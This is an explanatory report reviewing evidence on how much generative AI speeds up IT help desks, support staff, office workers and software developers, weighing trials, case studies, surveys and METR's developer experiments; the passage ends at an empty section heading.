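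*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) studied security analysts reviewing suspicious emails that employees had reported. With an AI agent, analysts caught up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They were faster partly because the agent put the most likely attacks first in the queue. Analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious, and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails.

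These trials are good evidence that the tools help with the tasks tested, but their effect in a normal working week is less certain. The conditional access trial tested only the four tasks that Microsoft had designed the agent to do. The two trials with freelancers took place in a simulated small company with tidy data, and participants earned more for being fast and accurate. In an actual company, an administrator also waits for approvals and asks colleagues why an odd rule exists. On the other hand, Microsoft let the comparison groups use other AI tools, and a quarter of the 2024 group did, so the measured gains are smaller than they would be against no AI at all.

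*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), also from Microsoft, used data from live operations rather than a laboratory. Such data are weaker evidence that the tool caused an improvement, because organisations that adopt it may differ from those that don't. A larger Danish dataset, which covers IT support specialists and other office workers, points to much smaller time savings than any of these trials.

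### Before and after at a service desk

Case studies follow whole help desks, usually without a comparison group. *Generative AI Implementation in Enterprises*, a detailed case study in Trinity College Dublin's repository, describes Apollo Tyres, an Indian manufacturer whose service desk has about 80 staff and supports employees in India and Europe. The company began testing generative AI there in early 2023, using it to sort tickets, translate between languages and draft replies. For example, if a ticket reads "VPN is not connecting", the system looks up fixes from old tickets and drafts a reply for the technician.

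| Measure | Before | Two months after |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resolve a query at first response | 3.28 hours | 1.65 hours |
| Time to resolve an incident | 67.3 hours | 40.5 hours |
| Tickets needing manual work | 680 | 475 |
| Customer satisfaction, out of 100 | 70 | 98 |

The evidence that AI helped is most convincing for translation. The desk had struggled for a decade with requests in seven European languages besides English, and a language model removes the translation delay almost at once. The other gains are harder to credit to AI because, around the same time, Apollo set up a new analytics team, retrained its staff, merged two sets of procedures and replaced its reporting software. Any of these changes could have shortened the wait for a fix, and two months is too short to show whether the gains lasted.

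Some of the paper's claims also don't match its data. It reports that the company's equipment lasted 20% longer, but the figures behind this, 126 and 151, are counts of "accurately identified assets". Repetitive queries fell from 26.6% to 20.5% of the total, which is a 23% drop, not the 30% the paper reports. Apollo's desk very probably got faster, but the case can't show how much of that was due to AI.

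### Deflected requests and solved ones

Vendors of self-service tools usually quote the share of requests that their product handles without a person, which can include problems that were never solved. In an invented example, a help desk receives 1,000 requests in a month, and its AI assistant handles 400 of them without a technician. If 90 of those 400 employees come back later with the same problem and 60 give up, the assistant has solved 250 problems.

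| What the company could report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests deflected | 400 ÷ 1,000 | 40% |
| All requests that the assistant solved | 250 ÷ 1,000 | 25% |
| Deflected requests that the assistant solved | 250 ÷ 400 | 62.5% |
| "Routine" requests that the assistant solved, if 291 count as routine | 250 ÷ 291 | 86% |

All four figures are true, and a company can choose which to publish. Technicians still handle 690 requests, made up of the 600 that the assistant never deflected and the 90 that came back. That is 310 fewer than before, but 60 of those went away only because employees gave up. To find out how many requests the assistant solved, the company would have to track repeat contacts and ask some of the employees who didn't come back whether their problem had gone away.

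The last row matches a claim by IBM. IBM says in *AskIT* that its internal assistant "resolves 86% of issues without a human intervention", but elsewhere on the same page it says 86% of "routine issues". IBM doesn't say what counts as routine, or whether a problem counts as resolved when the employee stops replying. In the invented example, 86% of routine issues was only 25% of all requests.

IBM offers better evidence than the percentage, though. Calls and chats to its support staff fell from more than a million a year in 2021 to fewer than 100,000 in 2025. A drop of over 90% is too large to be mostly people giving up, and satisfaction scores rose by 11.6 points after launch. But IBM only began the project in 2023, so the comparison includes two years without the assistant. In November 2021 it also spun off its infrastructure business, Kyndryl, with about 90,000 employees, which probably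 left fewer people to support. IBM also rewrote its help articles and began reminding employees to restart their computers, both of which would have prevented some calls without a chatbot. The assistant probably solves a large share of IBM's everyday problems, but we can't tell how large from the 86% figure.

Other claims are estimates of what an assistant could do. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a pilot of AI agents that diagnose and repair faults on employees' computers, such as an application that keeps crashing. It estimates that employees could solve 82% of cases without a technician. The researchers reached that figure by adding the cases where they rated their confidence high (39%) or medium (43%), not by counting repairs that lasted. They also estimate that the agents diagnose faults at least four times faster than a human, assuming that diagnosis takes up a tenth of the usual 26.5-minute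 support contact. The 23 people who filled in the questionnaire liked the system very much, but their answers don't show how many faults it fixed or how much time it saved.

### What is left for people

By late 2026, many IT requests no longer reach the help desk's own assistant or a technician. IT Brew's *Help desk pros notice employees going to LLMs first* reported in April that Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, had analyzed 85.5 million queries from its business customers. About 18% were technology questions, and 77% of those resembled requests that IT teams normally handle as tickets. That is roughly 12 million potential tickets, although some of those people would have searched the web or asked a colleague instead of contacting IT.

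When an employee takes a question to an outside chatbot, the company records neither a ticket nor a deflected request. If ten employees ask Perplexity why they can't open the same shared folder, the help desk may never learn that the folder's permissions are wrong. Ticket numbers also fall, and the company may credit its own assistant for the drop. Practitioners who spoke to IT Brew recommend an approved assistant connected to the company's documents and ticketing system, so that IT staff can see what people are asking.

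*Helping the helpdesk* (Ward, December 2026) describes a shift in Tier 1 support from simple chatbots to agents that decide on a series of steps and carry them out. It is less clear how far this shift has spread. Few of the system administrators in Action1's summer 2026 poll had AI fixing incidents for them.

The best trial of such an agent was at Alibaba in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, randomly chose 302 of 647 support workers to supervise an AI agent that talked to customers directly. The agent handled only simple, standard problems, which made up less than 10% of all chats. The supervising workers could step in at any time, and software also handed them chats that seemed to be going badly.

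Chats became shorter and customers came back about as often as before, but ratings fell substantially on the chats that the AI agent could take. Workers did well when they took over because the agent had reached the limit of what it could do. They did much worse when the software called them in because the customer was already upset, writing fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. They did better when they chose to take over earlier. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the strain of inheriting an angry customer. Pay may also have mattered, because workers earned a quality bonus on the chats that only people could handle, while their pay for the kind the agent could take depended only on the number of chats.

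The trial also had a benefit that a deflection rate doesn't measure. With the agent handling some of the work, workers switched away less often from the chats that needed a person. Across all chats, service got faster and quality hardly changed. The agent ran on a model from 2024, and a current one would probably fail less often, but employees will still be hard to please after a long, unsuccessful chat with a bot.

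As AI takes the easy requests, technicians' statistics start to look worse. In the invented example, suppose that the average request takes a technician 30 minutes, but the 310 that go away are simple ones, such as password resets, that take 10. The remaining 690 then take 39 minutes on average, which is 30% longer, although nobody is working more slowly. The desk has 31% fewer requests but only 10% less work, so a manager who cuts staff by 31% would leave it badly short of people. Noel Temena, a help-desk professional who spoke to IT Brew, expects fewer how-to questions and more technical ones, so the people who remain will need to know more. New technicians have traditionally learned by doing the easy tickets that AI is now taking.

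### Companies that changed their minds

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of AI in customer support. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also claimed a 25% drop in repeat enquiries, a more useful measure than most companies publish. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

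Klarna never withdrew the assistant, though news reports often treat its change of course as proof that the assistant failed. The company gave up the idea that it could do almost entirely without human support, but the assistant went on handling most of the chats. By late 2025 Klarna was crediting it with the work of more than 850 people.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to reverse its job cuts more completely. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, after introducing an AI voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank admitted that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, apologised, and let the staff keep their jobs.

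Even if the bank's figure was accurate, it was a poor argument for cutting 45 jobs. At a generous 15 minutes per call, 2,000 calls a week would take 500 hours, the work of about 13 full-time employees.

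## How much time does AI save office workers?

The large studies estimate that office workers who have AI tools save roughly 3% to 6% of the working week, or one to two hours. Most of these studies tested tools from 2024 or earlier, and their methods for estimating the saving vary a great deal. Support staff do much the same kind of work all day, so an assistant that shortens chats affects most of their job. Office workers split the week between email, meetings, documents and other work, and an AI tool may help with only some of it.

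### Less time on email, the same time in meetings

The most reliable measurements come from the extended version of Microsoft's randomised Copilot trial, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, which followed 7,137 workers for six months. Microsoft's software logged what they did in Outlook, Teams and Word.

Before the trial, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email. A Copilot licence cut that by 1.3 hours, or 11%. The drop appeared in the first month and lasted. Workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as before, and about as quickly, so they did the same correspondence in less time. They also spent 18 fewer minutes a week on email outside working hours.

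In May 2025 the researchers reported that regular users, meaning those who opened Copilot in at least half the weeks, saved 3.6 hours a week. In their November 2025 revision, the figure is two hours for the 80% of licence holders who used it, measured over the second half of the trial. The figure fell because the researchers divided a similar saving per licence among a different group of people, not because the tool got worse. The May figures imply that licences turned about 36% of people into regular users, and the saving of 1.3 hours per licence divided by 0.36 is 3.6. That calculation credits regular users with everything the occasional users saved, so two hours is the safer figure.

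Microsoft measures email time in sessions, which start when someone opens a message and continue until 15 minutes pass without them opening another. A worker who opens a message every ten minutes while writing a report is therefore counted as being on email the whole time. Copilot users bunched their email into fewer sessions, which lowers the measured time even if they read for just as long. This is probably one reason the trial's first paper, which looked at time spent reading email, recorded a drop of only 12 minutes per licence. Regular users gained almost four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour, which is valuable but not the same as gaining that much spare time.

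Participants used Copilot most often in Teams, where it summarises video meetings, but they spent as long in meetings as before. They also spent as long in Word and finished about as many documents. Documents that several people edited were finished about 14% sooner per licence, measured in calendar days rather than hours of work. Only about a third of participants used Word enough to be counted.

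The researchers' explanation is that people can change their own habits but need their colleagues' agreement to change shared ones. A worker can let Copilot summarise an inbox without consulting anyone, but shortening a meeting takes a decision by everyone who attends it. The median participant had only one close colleague with a licence. The researchers tested the idea by comparing participants with more and fewer licensed colleagues, and found no clear difference. But the test was weak, because even in the half with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot.

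A worker's employer predicted their AI use about twice as well as the time they had spent on email, writing and meetings before the trial did. The researchers couldn't tell why, but they suspect differences in training and management.

### Three British evaluations of the same software

From October to December 2024, the British government gave Copilot licences to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved 26 minutes a day on average, which would add up to 13 working days a year.

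The figure comes from one survey question. Near the end of the trial, the service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, and they picked a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts gave each person the middle of the chosen range, counted the top range as 60 minutes, and took the average. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked the estimates against measured times.

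About 36% of the licence holders answered. They were keener than the rest, since only 2% had never used Copilot, while about a fifth of all licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days, according to usage logs. If the others saved no time, the average over all 20,000 would be 9 minutes a day. So even if every answer was accurate, the true average is between 9 and 26 minutes.

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, also evaluated its own 1,000 licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It found nearly the same time savings as the cross-government evaluation, but no robust evidence that these savings were leading to higher productivity.

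The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and 300 did. For each use of Copilot, they recorded how long the task took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they had used the result, and whether they would have done the task at all without the tool. If they hadn't used the result, or wouldn't otherwise have done the task, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss. For example, if someone spent half an hour making a picture with Copilot that would otherwise have taken two hours, the diary would show a saving of an hour and a half. If the picture was never used, the analysts would change that to a loss of half an hour.

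| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | Hours saved after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a document | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising a meeting | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The adjustment is harsh in places, because a brainstorm that would not have happened without Copilot may still have been worth having. But it removes time savings on work that nobody would otherwise have done, which the cross-government question could not do.

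Multiplying each adjusted saving by the number of times the task appears in the diaries gives about 600 hours for 300 people, or two hours a week each. That is about 25 minutes a day, almost exactly the cross-government figure. Both numbers depend on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI, and on who chose to respond.

The department then tested some of the guesses. Six people with Copilot and five without did set tasks while an evaluator watched, and an analyst marked the work without knowing which group had done it. Copilot users summarised reports in 13 minutes on average, against 42 for the others, and did it better. They wrote emails only 13 seconds faster, although the diaries put the saving at 12 minutes per email. They took four and a half minutes longer to analyse data in Excel and got worse results, although the diaries showed a saving. They made slides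 almost eight minutes faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. With eleven people spread over four tasks, differences in skill could explain any one of these results, but the results are still a reason to doubt the diaries for everything except summaries.

The Department for Business and Trade's finding about productivity rests on little evidence. Its evaluators asked six colleagues without licences whether they had noticed any improvement, and they hadn't. The Government Digital Service had asked users how many minutes they saved, and the department also tried to find out whether saved time turned into more or better work. But the department says it collected little data on this because it was not one of the evaluation's main aims, so the evaluation leaves open whether productivity rose.

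A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), has a proper comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 head-office staff who had licences and 2,535 who didn't, matched by grade and business area. It compared the time the two groups reported spending on eight routine tasks and concluded that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

The 19-minute estimate depends heavily on the analysts' decision to adjust for interest in AI. When they adjusted only for grade, age, job and similar traits, the saving was 10 to 12 minutes. They reason that AI enthusiasts may spend longer on such tasks to begin with, for example by fiddling with their emails, so a simple comparison understates the time Copilot saves them. But the survey asked about interest in AI after people had been using Copilot for months, and the department acknowledges that this experience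 may have influenced their answers.

The 19 minutes also appear to be an average per task rather than a total for the day. The estimated savings on the eight tasks average 19 minutes and range from 9 for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. They add up to more than two and a half hours a day, but only 30% of users thought they were saving even one hour. Rough time ranges and differences between the two groups that the survey missed could easily produce an error of this size. The comparison group makes this the best-designed of the three evaluations, but the 19-minute figure is hard to use.

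### Surveys joined to payroll records in Denmark

Denmark has the best data for checking whether time savings lead to changes in pay or hours. Statistics Denmark can send a survey to any worker's official digital mailbox and link the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Emilie Vestergaard of the University of Copenhagen used these linked data to study 11 occupations where chatbots should help most, including IT support specialists, customer support staff, software developers, accountants and office clerks.

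In the first version of their study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported an average time saving of 3%, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour Danish week. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the updated version, uses answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They compared how pay and hours changed, from before ChatGPT's release until December 2024, for workers who took up chatbots and similar workers who didn't. The average effect was close to zero, and the data rule out anything larger than 2% in either direction (the 2025 version put the limit at 1%). They also found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, including IT support, or among people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains.

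AI could raise productivity even with zero effect on pay. Employers may keep the gain, and someone who finishes a report an hour early normally still gets paid for a full week. Humlum and Vestergaard could not look at company sales because their financial data ended in 2022. But the zero effect on pay does limit how much of any gain workers could have received as pay. If a 3% time saving had gone entirely into pay, the effect would have been large enough to detect.

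The Danish workers chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, which weakens the comparison in a way the Copilot trial avoids. Humlum and Vestergaard can see each person's earlier pay and hours, which helps, but they can't rule out a change in circumstances that coincided with ChatGPT's arrival.

By the end of 2024, people who had started using chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation, most often to IT support or clerical work, which require no formal qualification and where workers largely choose their own tools. Those who moved tended to enter better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but they were too few to change the average.

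A chatbot may give someone enough technical knowledge to take a help-desk job, which would fit the large gains new recruits made in the customer-support studies. Or people who were already planning a move into IT may have been quicker to try ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard favour the first explanation, but the data can't show whether it is right.

In Denmark too, chatbot use depended heavily on the employer. Where the employer did nothing, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work. Where it encouraged use, supplied its own chatbot and offered training, 93% had, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Part of this gap may reflect the kind of workplace that runs such programmes. Even in these workplaces, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay, hours or hiring.

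### The experiments of 2023

Early experiments found much larger gains, which people still quote. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals a writing task and let half of them use ChatGPT. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. The writers with ChatGPT were faster by 0.83 standard deviations, and their work was better by 0.45. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ, so a gain of 0.83 would take an average person past about 80% of the others.) The consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and the quality of their work rose by more than 40%.

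The study of consultants introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do. The gains above are for tasks inside the boundary. On a task the researchers deliberately chose from outside it, consultants with AI reached the right answer less often than those without. The study used models from early 2023, so it is no longer a guide to where the boundary lies.

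These experiments show that a model can speed up a task that suits it, but they are weak evidence of how much time it saves in an ordinary week. The researchers chose the tasks, gave participants all the necessary information and told them to concentrate on one thing. Participants did not have to notice that a task was suitable for AI, look for the right file, wait for a colleague's reply or attend a meeting about the result. The Copilot researchers studied documents in real offices and found far smaller time savings than Noy and Zhang had, and none for documents with a single editor.

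### Who gains

In most of the early experiments, the weakest performers gained the most. Among the consultants, the bottom half improved by 43% and the top half by 17%. But these experiments compared people within one firm or profession, where employers had already chosen people of fairly similar ability.

In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues recruited a wider range of people, 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45, and grouped them by whether they had completed more than half of a degree. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, and had to study several sources of information and reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A random half could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released that spring.

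Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the less educated group gained 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group gained 0.83, which shrank the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.14. In the chat logs, more educated people wrote more detailed requests and organised their work with the assistant better, which may explain why some of the gap remained.

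Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated users did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. But the gap between the two education groups widened again, to 0.20 standard deviations. Those who had relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task whether or not they had worked hard themselves, so a manager who saw only the finished email could not tell these two kinds of user apart. On the follow-up questions, only the heavy users who had also worked hard did much better.

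Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, looked for the skill that separates people who benefit from generative AI from those who don't. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. All took an exam before and after.

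The ChatGPT group did better on average, but the gains varied widely. A skill that Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence predicted who would benefit, while students' grades and prior knowledge did not. It means asking the model precise questions, checking its answers and refining them in several rounds. Students with a lot of this skill gained far more than average, while those with little gained hardly anything or did worse than they would have without ChatGPT. Giving beginners a map of the topics, with a suggested order, made the results more even.

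The idea is plausible and fits the Argentine chat logs, but the evidence for it is weaker than the summary suggests. Students rated their own competence in a questionnaire before the experiment, and the exam was about language models. Students who are confident about using ChatGPT may be more interested in that topic, and would then learn more about it in three days with any method. An experiment that measured students' competence directly and tested them on an unrelated subject would be more convincing.

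Other studies have found that stronger workers gain most. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the benefits went mainly to experienced developers. In another study, Kenyan entrepreneurs received business advice from an AI. The more successful ones did better as a result and the less successful ones did worse, with no clear effect on average.

The type of task may explain much of this disagreement. In the Argentine experiment, everything needed for a good answer was on the screen, so the model could do most of the work for anyone who asked. A shopkeeper, by contrast, has to decide which problem to ask about and recognise bad advice. By the same logic, AI should help a weak technician a great deal with a well-documented fault, and much less with a vague complaint that has several possible causes.

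### From a single task to the whole week

Unlike the trials, national surveys can measure how much AI helps all workers, including those who rarely use it. The polling company Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

In *Study*, an article for the news site Tech.co, Cawley (2026) reports that 65% of American workers in a Gallup poll said AI had improved their own productivity, and 7% said it had harmed it. Since only about half of workers use AI at work, the 65% is almost certainly a share of a narrower group, such as those who use it. Just 12% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how their organisation gets work done. The poll doesn't show how many hours workers saved.

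Suh and Oh's mid-2025 survey of Korean workers has the best recent national figures on hours saved. These figures can be compared with the other estimates if all of them are converted into a share of the working week, assuming a full week is 37 hours in Britain and Denmark and 40 elsewhere.

| Source | Whose average | Time saved per week | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* | Everyone with a Copilot licence | 1.3 hours, on email only | 3% |
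| Government Digital Service | Users who answered the survey | 2.2 hours | 6% |
| Department for Business and Trade | Staff who kept a diary | About 2 hours | 5–6% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbot users in 11 Danish occupations | About 1 hour | 3% |
| Suh and Oh | Koreans who had used AI in the past week | 1.5 hours | 3.8% |
| Suh and Oh | All Korean workers | 0.6 hours | 1.4% |

Only the first row is based on software logs and a random draw. The others rely on people's own estimates, which can be far off. The only figures above 4% are the two British ones, and both come largely from volunteers or enthusiasts. No row comes close to the 25% that the consultants saved.

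The gap between 25% and 1.4% doesn't mean that the consultants' experiment was wrong. The effect on the average worker is the product of three numbers:

average saving = share of workers who use AI × share of their time that goes on work AI helps with × time saved on that work

Suppose half of all workers use AI for tasks that take up 6 hours of their 40-hour week, and they finish those tasks 25% faster, as the consultants did. Each user then saves an hour and a half a week, or just under 4% of their working time, and the average saving across all workers is about 1.9%. These inputs are invented but reasonable, and the results are close to the Korean ones.

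In the May 2025 version of the trial, regular Copilot users cut their email time by 31%. This saved them 9% of their working time, because email took up less than a third of their week. Averaged over everyone with a licence, including those who seldom opened the program, the saving was 3% of working time.

The middle number in the formula, the hours of work AI helps with, probably has the most room to grow. Faster answers can't save more time than a task already takes, so a person who now drafts an email in two minutes has little left to gain there. If AI helped with 20 hours of their work each week and still saved 25% of that time, users in the example would save five hours instead of one and a half. That would require tools that can handle longer and messier tasks than summarising an inbox, and the assistants in these trials could not.

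## Can workers tell how much faster AI makes them?

Most estimates of time saved in office work come from the workers themselves. To estimate this well, workers have to know how long a task took and how long it would have taken without AI. METR has run two trials with software developers and a survey of technical staff to test whether people can do this. In the first trial, the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. METR knows of no other study that has compared workers' estimates with measurements of the same people's work.

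### The first trial, in early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who maintain open-source software. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed tasks that needed doing anyway, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time. Developers reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

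The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but this estimate is imprecise because there were so few developers, and the data fit anything from 2% to 39% longer. For a task that needs 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to take 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they thought they had taken 80, but the trial's result implies 119. Economists and machine-learning specialists who read a description of the trial were even further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

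The slowdown is plausible because these developers knew their code so well that they had little to gain from help. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and often had to read, test and correct a suggestion before rejecting it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and wrote the code by hand. The models also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd line of code had to stay because of old data. The slowdown seemed worse on the tasks the developers knew best.

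Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, thinks they take much longer to learn than most people expect, and notes that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. Becker and colleagues found no sign of improvement over a developer's first 50 hours with it. They originally reported that the one developer with more than 50 hours of practice had been about 25% faster with AI. A second developer later told them about having used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. That developer had been slower with AI, and counting both brings the gain for practised users down to roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle whether practice helps.

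### The second trial, when people refused to work without AI

METR began another trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using AI agents such as Claude Code, which can write and test code with little supervision. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Range that fits the data |
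|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the newer estimates rules out zero gain, but METR thinks both probably understate the gain because the trial was missing the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

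For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three, so it saves 18.5% overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 5%, no matter how carefully it randomizes the other seven.

People can be reluctant to give up a tool that doesn't save them time, though. After the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had made the group slower. METR's argument therefore depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. The blogger TFD (2026) tested this with METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This supports METR's argument only weakly,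 since TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger. TFD estimated a saving of 6% over the whole trial. A rough allowance for the missing people and tasks, which TFD deliberately tilted towards a large gain, raised this to 20%.

Selection may have affected the first trial too. One participant, in the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, agrees that it did but still finds the slowdown plausible. The results have made this developer less confident in the feeling of being faster with newer tools.

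Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and then had trouble saying how long the first task had taken.

### Speed and value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed the speed of their work and its value to them, their team or their managers. The median answer for speed was a threefold gain. METR asked three differently worded questions about value, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

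AI can speed up a worker's tasks by more than it raises the value of their work, because it changes which tasks they choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours a week on analysis that AI does not speed up. With AI, the researcher can build a website in 4 hours instead of 120, so they build one and spend the other 36 hours on analysis. That week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth no more than the 4 hours of analysis it replaced, the week's work is no more valuable than before.

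In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) turns this into a general rule:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

Old tasks are the mix of work someone would do without AI, and new tasks are the mix they do with it. The gain on old tasks compares the time needed for the old mix with and without AI, and the gain on new tasks does the same for the new mix. In the example, the gain on old tasks is 1, meaning no change, the gain on new tasks is 3.9, and the gain in value is somewhere between them. The researcher could have kept the old mix, so switching to the new one should not lower the value of the work. But the 116 hours saved overstate what the website is worth, because nobody would have spent 120 hours building it by hand. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something people do only because AI has made it much faster.

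The rule assumes people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly. The developers in the first trial did not know this. Someone who wrongly thinks AI is saving time may produce less value than before.

METR suspects that even the answers about value are too high. Its own employees gave lower figures than any other group in the survey, possibly because they knew about the first trial, although they may also do a different kind of work. METR also examined seven people who had answered "ten times" or more to at least two of the value questions. It was confident that two of them, whose published work it could see, had overstated their gains. Two more described results that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too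 little detail to judge.

The survey also asked people to look back to March 2025, and the median answer was that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The first trial was under way then, and its developers believed AI was saving them 20% of their time when it was in fact slowing them down. The survey covered different people in different jobs, who may really have gained, but their recollection is closer to what the trial's developers believed than to what METR measured.

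### Why people misjudge the gain

The developers in the first trial misjudged how much difference AI made to their speed, but they were good at judging time in general. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. The times they reported afterwards were also accurate. On tasks with screen recordings, AI added 24% to the time by the developers' own reports and 25% by the length of the recordings.

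The simplest explanation is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI. A developer who spends 119 minutes with AI on a task that would have taken 100 minutes without it has to imagine the shorter time. People may then fall back on what they expected. On average, the developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after about 30 hours of work each they still estimated that it had saved 20%. The trial shows that people can be accurate about time spent and wrong about time saved, but it can't prove that the lack of a remembered comparison is the cause.

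Another common suggestion is that work feels faster when it takes less effort, but this is mostly conjecture. One developer told METR that tasks felt like less effort with AI, while another noticed no difference. The number who kept using Cursor suggests that they got something out of it, which may have included easier work. But METR did not measure effort, so it can't say whether the developers who found the work easiest also misjudged their speed the most.

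People may also forget the time they spend waiting for AI and checking its output. In the recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on tasks where they could use AI reviewing and cleaning up its output, and 4% waiting for it, or roughly 15 of the 119 minutes in the earlier example. It is less clear that they forgot this time, because the times they reported matched the recordings and so must have included it. They could still have overlooked it when METR asked how much time AI had saved them, but nobody has tested this.

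There is better evidence that people count time "saved" on work they would not otherwise have done. In METR's survey, respondents reported a much larger gain in speed than in value. Most of the savings in the diaries at Britain's Department for Business and Trade shrank once analysts allowed for such work and for results that nobody used. The research group Epoch AI treats its estimates of time saved on AI-written code as an upper limit because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. But this can't explain the error in the first trial, where the developers had listed their tasks before the coin toss.

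Self-reported gains can also change a great deal from year to year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by Atlassian, a project-management software company. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Coding tools improved over that year, so the time they actually saved probably didn't fall that much. Developers may have become more realistic, or the survey may have reached different people. Either way, a company that relied on the first figure would have expected far too much.

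### Tools at the end of 2026

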